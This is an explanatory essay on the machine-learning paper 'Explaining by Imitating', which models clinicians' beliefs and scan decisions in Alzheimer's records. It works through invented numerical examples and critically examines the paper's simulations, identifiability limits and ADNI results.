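# "Explaining by Imitating": learning interpretable models of how clinicians decide

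## The problem and the model of the decision-maker

*Explaining by Imitating* (2023), by Alihan Hüyük, Daniel Jarrett, Cem Tekin and Mihaela van der Schaar, is a machine-learning paper about describing how a person makes decisions, using only a record of what that person saw and did. They first presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2021. Their method, Interpole, fits a two-part model to medical records. One part describes how a clinician's opinion of a patient changes as test results come in, and the other describes which opinions lead to which actions. They tested it on simulated doctors and on the records of a large Alzheimer's study.

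"Explaining by Imitating" seeks to explain which actions a clinician is more or less likely to take in any given situation, and why. This matters because clinical practice varies a good deal between regions and institutions, and the paper links much of that variation to the rising cost of care. Understanding this variation requires describing how one clinic's decisions differ from another's. Counting tests is not enough, because two doctors can order the same number of scans for different reasons. One may be cautious about early symptoms, while the other may misjudge how often a memory test gives a false alarm.

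### One patient, seen every six months

A 74-year-old man, for example, visits a memory clinic every six months. At each visit, the clinician has his score from a cognitive assessment and must decide whether to order an MRI scan of his brain, which costs money and may reveal nothing new. After two years, the record contains five scores, five decisions and the results of any scans. It does not contain his true condition at each visit, because nobody could observe it directly. The clinician had to infer from the scores and scans whether he was healthy, had mild cognitive impairment (MCI, the state between normal functioning and dementia) or had dementia. This problem is called partial observability.

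A clinician in that position has a belief, meaning a set of probabilities over the possible states, such as 20% healthy, 60% MCI and 20% dementia. With three states, every belief is a point in a triangle called the belief simplex. Each corner represents certainty about one diagnosis, and the centre represents complete uncertainty. Over a patient's successive visits, the clinician's belief traces a path across the triangle.

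A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given what the decision-maker has seen so far. Imitation learning fits a policy to reproduce the actions in a record of someone's behaviour. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, is ordinary prediction. A model learns from many visits to predict from the scores whether a scan followed.

Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would make the recorded behaviour optimal or nearly so. A reward function assigns a value to each outcome. In one example from van der Schaar's lecture slides, *Quantitative Epistemology* (2021), a correct diagnosis earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 36 and each round of monitoring loses 1.

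### Three criteria

Hüyük and colleagues say that a method for answering their question should be transparent by design, cope with partial observability and learn offline. As far as they know, no earlier method met all three criteria.

"Explaining by Imitating" calls a description transparent if it picks out the factors behind an individual decision, in language that clinicians already use. Reward functions do this poorly. Even if we know that a wrong diagnosis carries a penalty of 36 points, we have to solve a planning problem over all the man's possible futures to find out whether he will get a scan at his third visit. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022), a later paper from the same group, adds that inferring a reward function from behaviour has no unique answer, since many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

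The journal article *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* draws on computational learning theory to argue that in some cases no efficient procedure can translate an accurate but opaque model into a readable one without losing accuracy. That is a reason to make the model transparent from the start, though it is unclear whether a memory clinic would be one of those cases.

Partial observability makes transparency harder. If the clinician could see the patient's state directly, behavioural cloning would yield a short, readable list of what clinicians usually do in each state. When the history of visits matters, the usual remedy is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the past as a long string of numbers that readers can rarely interpret. Some imitation methods from robotics do use explicit, readable models of movement, but they require the robot's position and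 motion to be fully observable.

Learning offline means learning from existing records alone. Many imitation methods, including the best-known one, generative adversarial imitation learning, repeatedly run a half-trained policy and compare its results with the expert's, which nobody can do with patients. Pace (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Predictions, Policies, Rewards*, gives the same reason for working from records, but notes that they contain biases and unmeasured confounders, which are unrecorded influences on a decision.

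One older form of inverse reinforcement learning does handle both hidden states and offline data, but Hüyük and colleagues object to two of its assumptions. It assumes that the clinician's beliefs are unbiased, meaning that they match what a perfect reasoner with correct knowledge of the disease and the tests would believe, and that the clinician's actions are optimal for some reward function. Interpole drops both assumptions. This matters a great deal for auditing medical decisions, because a method that assumes beliefs are unbiased cannot detect mistaken ones.

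Finding such mistakes is one aim of a wider programme that van der Schaar, who leads a machine-learning lab at Cambridge, calls quantitative epistemology. In the abstract of her *ICML 2021 IMLH workshop keynote* (van der Schaar Lab, 2021), she describes it as a branch of machine learning that studies how people make decisions and tries to help them decide better. Its models should capture how people acquire information, what they attend to, how they form beliefs and how they turn knowledge into action. She hopes to use this work to identify cognitive biases, selective attention and imperfect memory, and to build systems that give people the information they need for a particular decision. Her slides describe the goal as partnering with people "to empower them, not to replace them". An undated lab page, *Forging Human-Machine Partnerships*, adds the aim of making the machine's reasoning understandable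 to the clinician as well.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) sets out the programme's general framework. It separates the forward problem of finding ideal behaviour from the inverse problem of describing how people actually behave. Van der Schaar sorts her lab's methods by what the researcher fixes beforehand and what the data then determine. Some methods infer a reward function, and another infers how much a clinician values speed relative to accuracy. For Interpole, the researcher fixes the list of states (healthy, MCI, dementia) and estimates everything else from the data. In her slides, its motivating question is "What are the subjective beliefs of the agent?"

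### How the belief changes

The part of the model that produces beliefs has the name decision dynamics. It consists of three quantities. The starting belief, b₁, is what the clinician thinks before the first visit. The transition function, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that a patient in state s moves to state s′ after action a. The observation function, O(z | a, s′), gives the probability of seeing result z after action a if the patient is now in state s′. After each visit the clinician's belief moves by this rule, Equation 1 in the paper:

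bₜ₊₁(s′) ∝ Σₛ bₜ(s) · T(s′ | s, aₜ) · O(zₜ | aₜ, s′)

Here bₜ(s) is the probability the clinician assigns to state s at visit t, aₜ is the action and zₜ is the result. The rule first estimates which state the patient has probably moved to since the last visit, then gives more weight to the states that would make the new result likely. The sign ∝ means that the values must be rescaled to add up to 1. Because each belief builds on the one before, the current point in the triangle summarises the entire history.

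In an invented example of the rule, the clinician's belief before a visit is 50% healthy, 40% MCI and 10% dementia. She thinks that over six months a healthy patient has a 20% chance of developing MCI, a patient with MCI has a 25% chance of progressing to dementia, and nobody recovers. Her belief therefore becomes 40% healthy, 40% MCI and 20% dementia. The man then gets a score that suggests questionable impairment. She thinks that 20% of healthy people, 60% of people with MCI and 40% of people with dementia would get such a score. Multiplying her belief in each state by the chance of the score in that state gives 0.08, 0.24 and 0.08, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a new belief of 20% healthy, 60% MCI and 20% dementia.

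If she instead thinks that only 5% of healthy people would score so badly, with the other numbers unchanged, the same visit leaves her belief at about 6% healthy and 71% MCI. Neither calculation uses the true false-alarm rate, and Hüyük and colleagues stress this feature of the model most. T and O have the mathematical form of a model of a disease and its tests, but they describe the clinician's beliefs, which may differ from how the disease and the tests really behave. A method that estimated the true false-alarm rate and assumed she knew it would put her belief in the wrong place in the triangle. It would then have to attribute her extra scans to something else, perhaps a preference for scanning.

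The researcher chooses the list of states, and the model can only represent beliefs about the states on that list. Hüyük and colleagues defend their choice by noting that the medical literature already describes dementia in these three stages and that doctors reason with them. They also do not claim to recover anyone's real intentions. Interpole describes how a clinician is "effectively" behaving, in their word, meaning that she acts as though she updated her beliefs by this rule. This is a weaker claim than the talk of a thought process might suggest, since the formula does not show whether she actually reasons this way.

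### From belief to action

The other part of the model turns a belief into a choice. Each action a gets one point of its own, a mean vector μₐ, with one entry per state and entries that add up to 1. The closer the clinician's belief lies to an action's point, the more likely she is to take that action. Equation 2 in the paper makes this exact:

π(a | b) = exp(−η‖b − μₐ‖²) / Σₐ′ exp(−η‖b − μₐ′‖²)

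The left-hand side is the policy, the probability of action a given belief b. The term ‖b − μₐ‖² is the squared distance between the belief and the action's mean, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions. The inverse temperature η sets how strongly these distances affect the clinician's choice. At η = 0 she picks at random, and as η grows she comes closer to always taking the action whose mean is nearest to her belief.

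The earlier belief of 20% healthy, 60% MCI and 20% dementia can be written as (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). If the mean for ordering a scan is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) and the mean for not ordering one is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the squared distance from the belief to the scan mean is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.02, and to the no-scan mean it is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0 = 0.32. With η = 1, the chance of a scan is e^(−0.02) / (e^(−0.02) + e^(−0.32)), or about 57%. With η = 5, it rises to about 82%.

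The clinician who underrates false alarms, whose belief is 6% healthy and 71% MCI, would order the scan about 94% of the time at η = 5. Her means and η are the same as before, so the increase from 82% comes entirely from the one mistaken number in O. Telling her which number is wrong would be more useful than telling her that she orders too many scans.

Policies in reinforcement learning often have a similar exponential form, but with the expected future reward of each action in the exponent instead of a distance. Computing that reward requires solving the planning problem again and assuming that the clinician is pursuing a reward function of the right kind. Equation 2 needs only the distances. It describes the beliefs at which this clinician tends to order a scan, but does not explain why a scan would be worth ordering at those beliefs.

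With only two actions, moving the two means twice as far apart around the same midpoint changes the probabilities exactly as doubling η would. The choice in the Alzheimer's records is between scan and no scan, so Hüyük and colleagues set η to 1 and let the distance between the means vary instead.

### What a straight boundary can describe

A decision region is the part of the triangle where one action is the most likely, and a decision boundary is the line where it gives way to another. The shape of the regions follows from Equation 2. For two actions, taking the logarithm of the odds gives

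log [π(scan | b) / π(no scan | b)] = η(‖b − μ(no scan)‖² − ‖b − μ(scan)‖²)

When the squares are expanded, the two ‖b‖² terms cancel. The remaining expression is linear in the belief, so the points where the two actions are equally likely form a straight line. In the invented example, the right-hand side equals η times (probability of MCI − probability of healthy − 0.1). A scan is therefore the more likely choice when the clinician's probability for MCI exceeds that for good health by more than ten percentage points.

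With more than two actions, the same argument gives a straight line between each pair. The region for an action is the part of the triangle on that action's side of every line separating it from another action. This region is convex, meaning that if two beliefs lie in it, so does every belief between them. Each action has at most one such region.

A single line can still separate any one corner of the triangle from the other two. For example, at η = 5 the invented clinician orders a scan about 99% of the time when she is certain of MCI, 38% of the time when she is certain of dementia, and less than 1% of the time when she is certain that the patient is healthy.

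The model cannot, however, represent a doctor who scans when unsure and stops once she is sure of any of the three diagnoses. Her no-scan region would contain all three corners of the triangle, where she is sure, and because the region is convex, it would contain the whole triangle. Whatever the means and η, the log odds of a scan at any belief are the average of the log odds at the corners, weighted by the belief, so in the model an undecided clinician is never more likely to scan than she is at the corner where she scans most.

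This is an awkward limitation, because the behaviour it rules out is a sensible way to use a test. Pace and colleagues point to a published guideline for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease in which investigation continues only until the clinician has confirmed the diagnosis. They also criticise Interpole's geometry, on slightly different grounds. In their comparison, Interpole could not account for the drop in scans after a diagnosis of dementia, which they attribute to a need for "discontinuous action regions". That overstates the limits of what the model can represent, because a line that cuts off the MCI corner leaves the healthy and dementia corners together on the no-scan side, as in the invented example. The objection does hold for a clinician who also stops scanning once she is sure of MCI.

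The limit also depends on how the researcher labels the actions. If the data recorded "stop and diagnose MCI" and its two counterparts as separate actions, each could have a mean near its own corner of the triangle, and the scan could have a mean in the middle. The model would then describe the doctor who scans when in doubt. It fails only when the researcher labels every decision not to scan as the same action, whatever the reason for it.

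### Decision trees

Clinical guidelines often take the form of a decision tree, a branching set of questions that ends in a recommendation. Hüyük and colleagues show in an appendix that a tree can be written as a special case of their model, although Interpole does not fit trees itself. Each place in the tree is a state, and each test result moves the patient to the next place, with no way back. If the states determine the results with certainty, the belief update simply follows a path down the tree. Otherwise, each path has a probability.

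The use of this is that guidelines contain vague words. In the appendix's example, doctors test every new patient for a disease that has two sub-types, and they test for the sub-type only if they see a "significant risk" that the patient is ill. The tree does not define a significant risk. In the model, the doctors' belief after the first test is a probability of disease, and at that point they either order the sub-type test or declare the patient healthy. The switch comes halfway between the two means:

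b₂(diseased) > [μ(sub-type test)(diseased) + μ(declare healthy)(diseased)] / 2

If the fitted mean for the sub-type test put 0.5 on the diseased state and the mean for declaring the patient healthy put 0.1, these doctors would in practice be treating any probability of disease above 30% as a significant risk. The threshold is halfway between the two values when both means divide their weight between "healthy" and "diseased" alone. Hüyük and colleagues offer this as an illustration and did not estimate such a threshold for any real guideline.

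Pace and colleagues fit trees with a method called POETREE. The tree takes the patient's latest results and a short list of numbers that summarises earlier visits. At each fork, a weighted sum of these inputs gives the probability of going right instead of left. Each leaf, or end point, holds fixed probabilities for the actions, a new summary for the next visit and a forecast of the patient's next results. Training begins with a single fork and splits the leaves one at a time, keeping a split only if it improves performance on validation records. It then tunes the whole tree and removes branches that patients rarely reach. To make the tree readable, Pace and colleagues reduce each fork to a threshold on one observation, and the patient's history shifts this threshold from visit to visit.

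The same action can appear at several leaves, so a tree can represent a doctor who scans in doubtful cases and stops in clear ones. POETREE also doesn't need a list of disease states, but it doesn't represent beliefs about disease. It summarizes the past as a set of numbers that, as Pace and colleagues concede, may not be interpretable, and nothing in the tree corresponds to a clinician's mistaken idea of how often a test gives a false alarm.

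## Fitting the model, and tests on simulated doctors

To fit Interpole, a researcher looks for the starting belief, transition function, observation function, action means and η that make the recorded decisions and test results probable. The record does not contain the clinician's beliefs, but each candidate set of values implies a belief at every visit, and each belief implies a probability for the action she took.

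The likelihood, Equation 4 in the paper, contains one factor for each action and one for each result. In the notation of the earlier equations, it is

P(D | θ) = ∏ᵢ ∏ₜ π(aₜ | bₜ) · [Σₛ Σₛ′ bₜ(s) · T(s′ | s, aₜ) · O(zₜ | aₜ, s′)]

Here D is the set of records, θ stands for all the unknown values, and the products run over patients i and visits t. The action term, π, is the probability that a clinician with belief bₜ would take the recorded action. The observation term, in square brackets, is the probability of the test result under her own model of the disease and the tests. The belief update divides by this same probability so that the new belief adds up to 1.

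The two terms can favour different answers, as the 74-year-old man's visit shows. If the clinician thinks that 20% of healthy people would get his score, the probability of the score is 0.08 + 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.40, and at η = 5 she then orders a scan 82% of the time, so the product is about 0.33. If she thinks that only 5% of healthy people would get it, the score has probability 0.34 and she orders the scan 94% of the time, so the product is about 0.32. When the record shows a scan, the lower false-alarm rate makes the scan more probable but the score less probable, so this one visit barely helps to choose between the two rates.

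### The fitting loop

Because the patients' true states are not recorded, Hüyük and colleagues fit the model with a procedure based on expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for models with hidden variables. The procedure starts from a guess at θ, then alternates between estimating the states and improving the guess.

A forward-backward pass estimates the states. The forward half goes through the visits in order and applies the belief update. The backward half starts at the last visit and uses later results to revise the estimates of earlier states. For example, a very poor score at the fifth visit makes MCI at the fourth more likely. The clinician did not have this hindsight, and it only helps fill in the missing states for the next step, without entering her modelled beliefs.

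A gradient step then moves θ slightly in the direction that raises its expected log posterior, averaged over the possible states. (The posterior is the likelihood multiplied by a prior, which expresses how plausible each θ was before anyone looked at the data.) Ordinary EM would set θ to its best value in this step, but here T and O also affect the beliefs in every action term, so no simple formula gives the best values. The procedure stops when the posterior no longer improves.

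Hüyük and colleagues call the method Bayesian, but the loop returns only the most probable θ it has found, not a range of plausible values. If two quite different accounts of a clinician's beliefs fit the records equally well, the loop will return one without indicating that the other exists. Like other hill-climbing procedures, it can also stop at a local peak.

### The cost of a reward function

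Two propositions explain why Interpole describes choices by distances rather than rewards. According to Proposition 1, if the policy comes from a reward function, computing each gradient is at least as hard as solving the planning problem. Every small change to T or O then requires a new plan. With two actions and three possible scores, a patient seen ten times has more than 60 million possible histories, and a planner has to consider what the clinician would do in each.

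Proposition 2 covers the mean vectors. Their gradient needs only backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks, which applies the chain rule backwards through a calculation. In this case, the calculation is the sequence of belief updates for the visits that took place, followed by a few distances. Both propositions are about how much computation exact gradients require. They don't show that the distance rule describes doctors better than rewards do, and a researcher who prefers rewards can still use approximate planning.

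### DIAG and BIAS

In a simulation, researchers set the doctor's beliefs, so they can compare them with the fitted ones. Hüyük and colleagues built two simulations, DIAG and BIAS, in which a patient is either healthy or diseased. At each visit, a diagnostic test comes back positive or negative, and the doctor either keeps monitoring or declares the patient healthy or diseased. The doctor in DIAG has accurate beliefs about the test, so a method that assumes unbiased beliefs is at no disadvantage there. The doctor in BIAS believes the test misses 20% of diseased patients, when it really misses 40%.

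Belief mismatch measures how far the fitted beliefs are from the simulated doctor's, with zero for a perfect match. In BIAS it was 0.0038 for Interpole and about 22 times as large (0.083 to 0.085) for the rival methods that also model beliefs. The error in predicting when the doctor would settle on a diagnosis, called stopping-time error, differed much less between methods. A method could therefore estimate the doctor's beliefs badly and still predict her behaviour fairly well.

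In BIAS, suppose the doctor starts out 50% confident that the patient is healthy, and the patient's condition does not change. Negative results occur in 60% of healthy patients, and she thinks they occur in 20% of diseased ones, so each negative result multiplies her odds of health by 60/20 = 3. After two negatives her odds are 9 to 1, or 90% confidence. The true rate in diseased patients is 40%, so each negative should multiply her odds by only 60/40 = 1.5, and two should leave her 69% confident.

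These figures match the thresholds that Hüyük and colleagues plot for this case, roughly 90% with the biased beliefs and 70% with unbiased ones. The two accounts call for different remedies, because a doctor who declares patients healthy at 70% confidence is taking too many risks, whereas one who waits for 90% is careful but mistaken about the test's accuracy.

With sharp thresholds, the two accounts predict a declaration of health at the same visits for the first six results. They differ only on long, mixed records. Suppose the results alternate, starting with a negative. Under the true rates, each positive cancels the negative before it, so confidence in health moves between 60% and 50% indefinitely. For the biased doctor, a positive only doubles the odds of disease and a negative carries more weight, so her confidence in health rises slowly and passes 90% at the seventh result. Few patients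 have such a record, which may be why the stopping-time errors were so close.

### Two doctors with the same record

In harder cases, no record, however long, can separate two accounts of a doctor's decisions. For example, suppose the BIAS doctor, who believes that negative results occur in 60% of healthy and 20% of diseased patients, declares a patient healthy as soon as she is 90% sure. A colleague does so at 75%, and believes that negative results occur in about 49.5% of healthy and 28.6% of diseased patients. Both start out 50% sure that the patient is healthy, and the patient's condition doesn't change.

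A negative result multiplies the colleague's odds of health by √3, and a positive result multiplies his odds of disease by √2. For the BIAS doctor, these factors are 3 and 2, so his odds are always the square root of hers. Her threshold of 90% corresponds to odds of 9, so his corresponds to odds of 3, or 75%. If his threshold for diagnosing disease follows the same rule (her 80%, for example, becomes his 67%), the two doctors act identically after every sequence of results.

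| | 90% doctor | 75% doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Believed rate of negatives, healthy patients | 60% | 49.5% |
| Believed rate of negatives, diseased patients | 20% | 28.6% |
| Confidence in health after one negative | 75% | 63% |
| After two negatives | 90% | 75% |
| After a negative and a positive | 60% | 55% |

For every threshold between 50% and 100%, some pair of beliefs about the test would produce the same record. For example, a doctor would leave that record if she waited for 98.8% and thought that negatives occur in 77% of healthy patients and 9% of diseased ones. We can still infer the relative weight of the two results from the actions. All these doctors give a negative about 1.6 times the weight of a positive in log odds, whereas the true rates give them equal weight. A long enough record can therefore show that the doctor does not hold the true rates, but not how confident she is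 when she acts.

The difference matters when someone tries to correct the mistake. If both doctors learn the test's true error rates and keep their thresholds, the 75% doctor will declare a patient healthy once negative results outnumber positive ones by three, while the 90% doctor will wait for a margin of six.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove a general version of this point for AI systems. In their medical example, an AI system chooses treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Two different internal models fit everything an observer has seen, but they lead to opposite choices of treatment once a second drug holds the patient's blood pressure at a set level. Bellot and colleagues derive limits on what the system could prefer in this new situation, and here the limits are too wide to rule out either treatment.

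### How Interpole separates them

Interpole's doctors switch gradually rather than sharply, which gives a researcher extra information. By Equation 2, a change in belief shifts the log odds of declaring health instead of waiting by a proportional amount. Two negatives raise the 90% doctor's belief by 25 percentage points and then 15, so the second should shift these log odds 60% as much as the first. For the 75% doctor, the rises are about 13 and 12 points, so the second shift should be 87% as large as the first. With enough visits, the researcher could tell these patterns apart.

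This evidence and the fitted beliefs both depend on the choice rule in Equation 2, which is an assumption about doctors. If a doctor's readiness to stop depended on her odds instead of her probability, a colleague with half-sized steps and twice the sensitivity would again match her exactly.

The observation term also helps to break the tie, but it does so by treating real test results as draws from the doctor's own model, an assumption that is false for a biased doctor. If half the patients in BIAS are diseased, half of all first tests come back negative. The 90% doctor's model predicts 40%, and the 75% doctor's predicts 39%. The term therefore slightly favours the 90% doctor, but it favours the true error rates over either of them. It pulls the estimate from a biased doctor's actual beliefs towards the correct ones, which is awkward in a method meant to find such biases.

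The low mismatch in BIAS shows that the pull did little damage there. But the test was easier than a real audit because Hüyük and colleagues gave Interpole the true T, b₁ and η and left it to learn the rest. They report "invariances" between b₁ and O, meaning that a change in one can make up for a change in the other. For instance, a doctor who starts at 69% and lets each negative double her odds also reaches 90% after two negatives. BIAS is good evidence that Interpole can recover a mistaken error rate when the other parts of the doctor's thinking are known, but much weaker evidence that it can recover all of them together.

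### What has to be assumed

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study the same kind of ambiguity in inferring goals. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. Any reward function is then compatible with any behaviour, since some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward. More data cannot help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the person's policy perfectly.

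Preferring simple explanations does not help either, because someone who maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who minimises its opposite, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add assumptions about the person's goals or reasoning that behaviour alone cannot justify.

Interpole has no reward function, so their theorem does not apply to it directly, but the two doctors show a similar problem, with beliefs and thresholds in place of rewards and planners. Interpole gives a definite answer because the researcher chooses the list of states, the belief-update rule and Equation 2.

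In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett and colleagues accept the impossibility result and therefore have the researcher fix some parameters beforehand. Fitting then finds the values of the remaining parameters that best match the observed behaviour. In their main example, these values describe how flexibly a person acts, how optimistic her picture of the world is compared with a neutral one, and how readily her beliefs adapt to surprises. Using one number for optimism leaves less room for compensating errors than fitting a free error rate for every test result, but it also gives less information about which belief is wrong.

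They make the same limited, "as-if" claim for their fitted values as Hüyük and colleagues do for Interpole's, and they suggest Bayesian inference for parameters that cannot be determined from the data. If the records could not separate the 75%, 90% and 98.8% doctors, a full posterior would show that all three explain the records about equally well. Interpole cannot show this because it gives only a single estimate.

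Recent work confirms that what the observer knows matters a great deal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) points out that when an agent cannot see the true state, different hidden dynamics can produce identical behaviour across a range of goals. It proposes inferring the agent's predictions about future observations rather than the hidden states.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a stricter result for an observer who sees only actions. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs and misreads the payoffs at a fixed rate. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased user in a world with different payoffs. In simulations, classifiers given up to 800 choices per user tried to tell the two apart and were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. An observer who also saw the payoffs could distinguish them. Interpole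 is closer to this second observer, because medical records include the test results.

Biechy and colleagues also tried intervening by forcing an option to fail repeatedly. Within 16 to 27 rounds, this let them identify confirmation bias, in which a user discounts bad news more the surer she is. The same intervention can reveal nothing about a fixed misreading, which is closer to the BIAS doctor's mistake. It also couldn't be used on working clinicians, because it would mean feeding them false test results, and Biechy and colleagues say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited.

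Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) report a more encouraging result in *More Than Irrational*. Their simulated agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and must turn towards the matching one, but its memory of the object may decay on the way. They needed fewer than 100 steps to recover the rate of decay and track the agent's mistaken beliefs. However, they assumed that the observer already knows how the environment works and what form the memory failure takes, and has to estimate only its strength.

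Interpole assumes less about the size of a doctor's errors, but it could not represent a decaying memory. Such a memory can change what the agent thinks it saw several steps ago, whereas Interpole computes each new belief from the previous belief and the newest result.

### A doctor who follows a fixed rule

Pace and colleagues tested Interpole on a different kind of simulated doctor when they introduced POETREE, their decision-tree method. Their dataset, SYNTH, contains 1,000 patients followed for nine steps. The doctor treats a patient if any of the last three tests was positive, and otherwise does not. Each record also includes ten irrelevant measurements.

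They scored the methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher chance of treatment to a randomly chosen visit where the doctor treated than to one where she did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Interpole scored 0.84, POETREE 0.99 and a recurrent neural network 0.98. They also used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, where lower is better. Interpole scored 0.12 and POETREE 0.01.

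Pace and colleagues attribute POETREE's lead to its flexibility, its weaker assumptions and its ability to handle many measurements. They also suggest that earlier work cannot capture the factors behind these decisions. That goes too far, because a belief model can reproduce this rule. Suppose a doctor believes that healthy people never test positive, that the test misses half of diseased patients, and that between visits 30% of diseased patients recover and nobody falls ill. A positive result raises her belief that the patient is diseased to 100%, and three negatives in a row then lower it to 54%, 23% and 9%. If she starts at 10% and treats above 15%, she treats exactly when at least one of the last three tests was positive.

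Interpole therefore probably falls short because of how it is fitted. The ten extra measurements are a likely cause, since the observation term has to account for every recorded result, including those the doctor ignores, while the action term depends on only one of them. But SYNTH changes both the doctor's rule and the number of measurements, so we can't tell from the scores which one matters. POETREE also had trouble with SYNTH. Its usual leaves, which store a fixed summary of the past, were hard to train, so Pace and colleagues switched to a more complex version that carries the earlier summary forward.

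## What the model says about real Alzheimer's records

Researchers don't know real clinicians' true beliefs, as they do with simulated ones, so they can only check how well the model predicts decisions and whether its account makes sense. Hüyük and colleagues applied Interpole to records from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American study that follows healthy older people, people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and people with Alzheimer's disease. For each visit, the model predicts whether the patient got an MRI scan.

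### Three visits per patient

The visits are six months apart, and almost all include a CDR-SB score (Clinical Dementia Rating, Sum of Boxes), which measures cognitive and functional impairment. Hüyük and colleagues sort the scores into three bands: normal, questionable impairment, and mild or severe dementia. A scan shows the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that supports memory and shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. The researchers class this volume as below average, average or above average, and add a fourth category for visits where no scan was ordered. Three score bands and four scan categories give 12 possible observations.

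The original data covered 1,737 patients. Removing visits without a score and visits a year or more after the previous one left 1,626 patients, typically with three visits each, so Interpole usually has only three yes-or-no decisions per patient to learn from.

In the model, the clinician decides whether to order a scan before seeing that visit's score and scan result. (The clinician in the earlier examples already had the score.) The clinician therefore starts with the same belief about every patient, and the predicted chance of a scan at the first visit is the same for all of them. A sudden worsening in the score can't affect the decision until the next visit.

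Someone has to name the three states after the fitting, which starts from random values of T, O and b₁ and uses only scans and scores, not diagnoses. Swapping two states throughout the model does not change how well it fits, so all six ways of assigning the names to the corners of the triangle are equally good. Checking which state makes normal scores most likely might settle the choice, but the paper gives no rule. ADNI also records a diagnosis for each patient. Comparing these diagnoses with the fitted beliefs would have been a useful check, but the paper reports no such comparison.

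### Who decided on the scans

Hüyük and colleagues treat each scan as a choice in which the clinician weighs useful information against cost. But ADNI's *Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Protocol* (2005) describes a fixed schedule. All participants would have an MRI "at specified intervals" for two to three years, and the intervals depended on the group a participant joined at the start.

| Group | Planned participants | Months of visits | Scans, at one per visit |
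|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 200 | 0, 6, 12, 24, 36 | 1,000 |
| MCI | 400 | 0, 6, 12, 18, 24, 36 | 2,400 |
| Mild Alzheimer's disease | 200 | 0, 6, 12, 24 | 800 |

The last column adds up to 4,200, the number of scans on standard-strength machines in ADNI's *MRI Technical Procedures Manual* (2010). ADNI therefore planned a scan for every participant at every visit. It also reimbursed the sites, so their clinicians did not have to decide whether a scan was worth its price.

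This first phase was to recruit only 800 people, so the 1,737 patients must include people from later phases, when the schedule changed. For new participants in the second phase, ADNI (2012) planned scans at screening, at three and six months, and then every year. An update ended all three- and six-month scans in October 2013, so patients without a six-month scan after that date were following the schedule.

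A scan could also be missing for practical reasons. ADNI let second-phase participants take a reduced set of tests after their first visit if they couldn't or didn't want to complete the full set. According to its scanning manual, ADNI offered no sedation and excluded people with pacemakers, and too much movement could make a scan unusable. A clinician may sometimes have skipped a scan because it seemed pointless, but every missing scan in Interpole's data is labelled "not ordered", whatever the reason.

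The schedule also makes the fitted states harder to interpret. The action term in the likelihood favours any hidden state that helps predict scans, whether or not it is related to disease. A state that looks like a stage of dementia might partly reflect a patient's place in the schedule.

### Four patients

Hüyük and colleagues trace the paths of four real patients across the triangle to show how an auditor could use Interpole. After the first visit, the modelled belief about a typical healthy patient stays close to the decision boundary, where a scan is about as likely as not. This patient got a scan at about half the visits. Another typical patient moved from MCI towards dementia and got a scan at every visit.

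Another patient had no scan at the first two visits, although the model strongly favoured one both times. After a scan at the third visit, the model's belief that the patient was cognitively impaired rose to near-certainty, and Hüyük and colleagues conclude that the clinicians could have known this 12 months earlier. That doesn't follow, because the patient may have got worse during the year. The model also updates its belief on the CDR-SB score and the scan together, so the score may have caused much of the jump. A clinician in their survey made a similar objection about an example patient, whose rising CDR-SB already showed the impairment.

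The remaining patient had a scan at every visit, and the last two scans barely changed the modelled belief. They were still worth having, because the patient's scores suggested impairment and a different hippocampal result could have moved the belief sharply towards MCI. Interpole can calculate the effect of such a result whether or not a clinician chose the scan, which a list of past scores and scans could not show.

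### Late diagnoses

Hüyük and colleagues then apply the same reasoning to the whole dataset. They call a diagnosis "belated" if the patient had no scan at a visit where the model's estimated probability of a scan was above 50%, and a later scan led to at least 90% confidence in a diagnosis. By this definition, 6.5% of patients (about 106 people) had a belated diagnosis.

The test for a missed scan is weak. If the model assigns a 75% probability to a scan at each of two visits, 44% of patients would be expected to miss at least one even if every clinician followed the usual policy. The schedule could also make a scan look missed. A patient who joined after October 2013 would have a scan at the start, none at six months and another at a year. If the model predicted a scan at six months and reached high confidence after the one at a year, this patient's diagnosis would be classed as belated.

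ADNI also assigned participants to diagnostic groups when they joined, without waiting for these scans. To enter the MCI group, for example, people needed a memory complaint, a poor result on a story-recall test and a mild impairment rating, while still managing their daily activities. The "belated" label therefore identifies patients who had a gap in their scans followed by a confident modelled belief, and is not evidence that a doctor missed something.

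The rate was 9.3% among patients who showed signs of MCI or dementia at their first visit. These patients made up 68.4% of the total, so the overall rate implies a rate of only about 0.6% among the rest. The rate was also 9.3% among patients over 75, and it was 8.8% among carriers of ApoE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. These differences might matter in an ordinary clinic, where a late scan can delay a diagnosis. In ADNI, they could also reflect when people joined or how well they tolerated the scanner.

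The figures for men and women are inconsistent. Hüyük and colleagues report belated diagnoses in 7.2% of women and 6.0% of men. Because women were 45.4% of the patients, they should account for half of the belated diagnoses, but the paper puts their share at 39%. It would be unwise to draw any conclusion about sex differences from these numbers.

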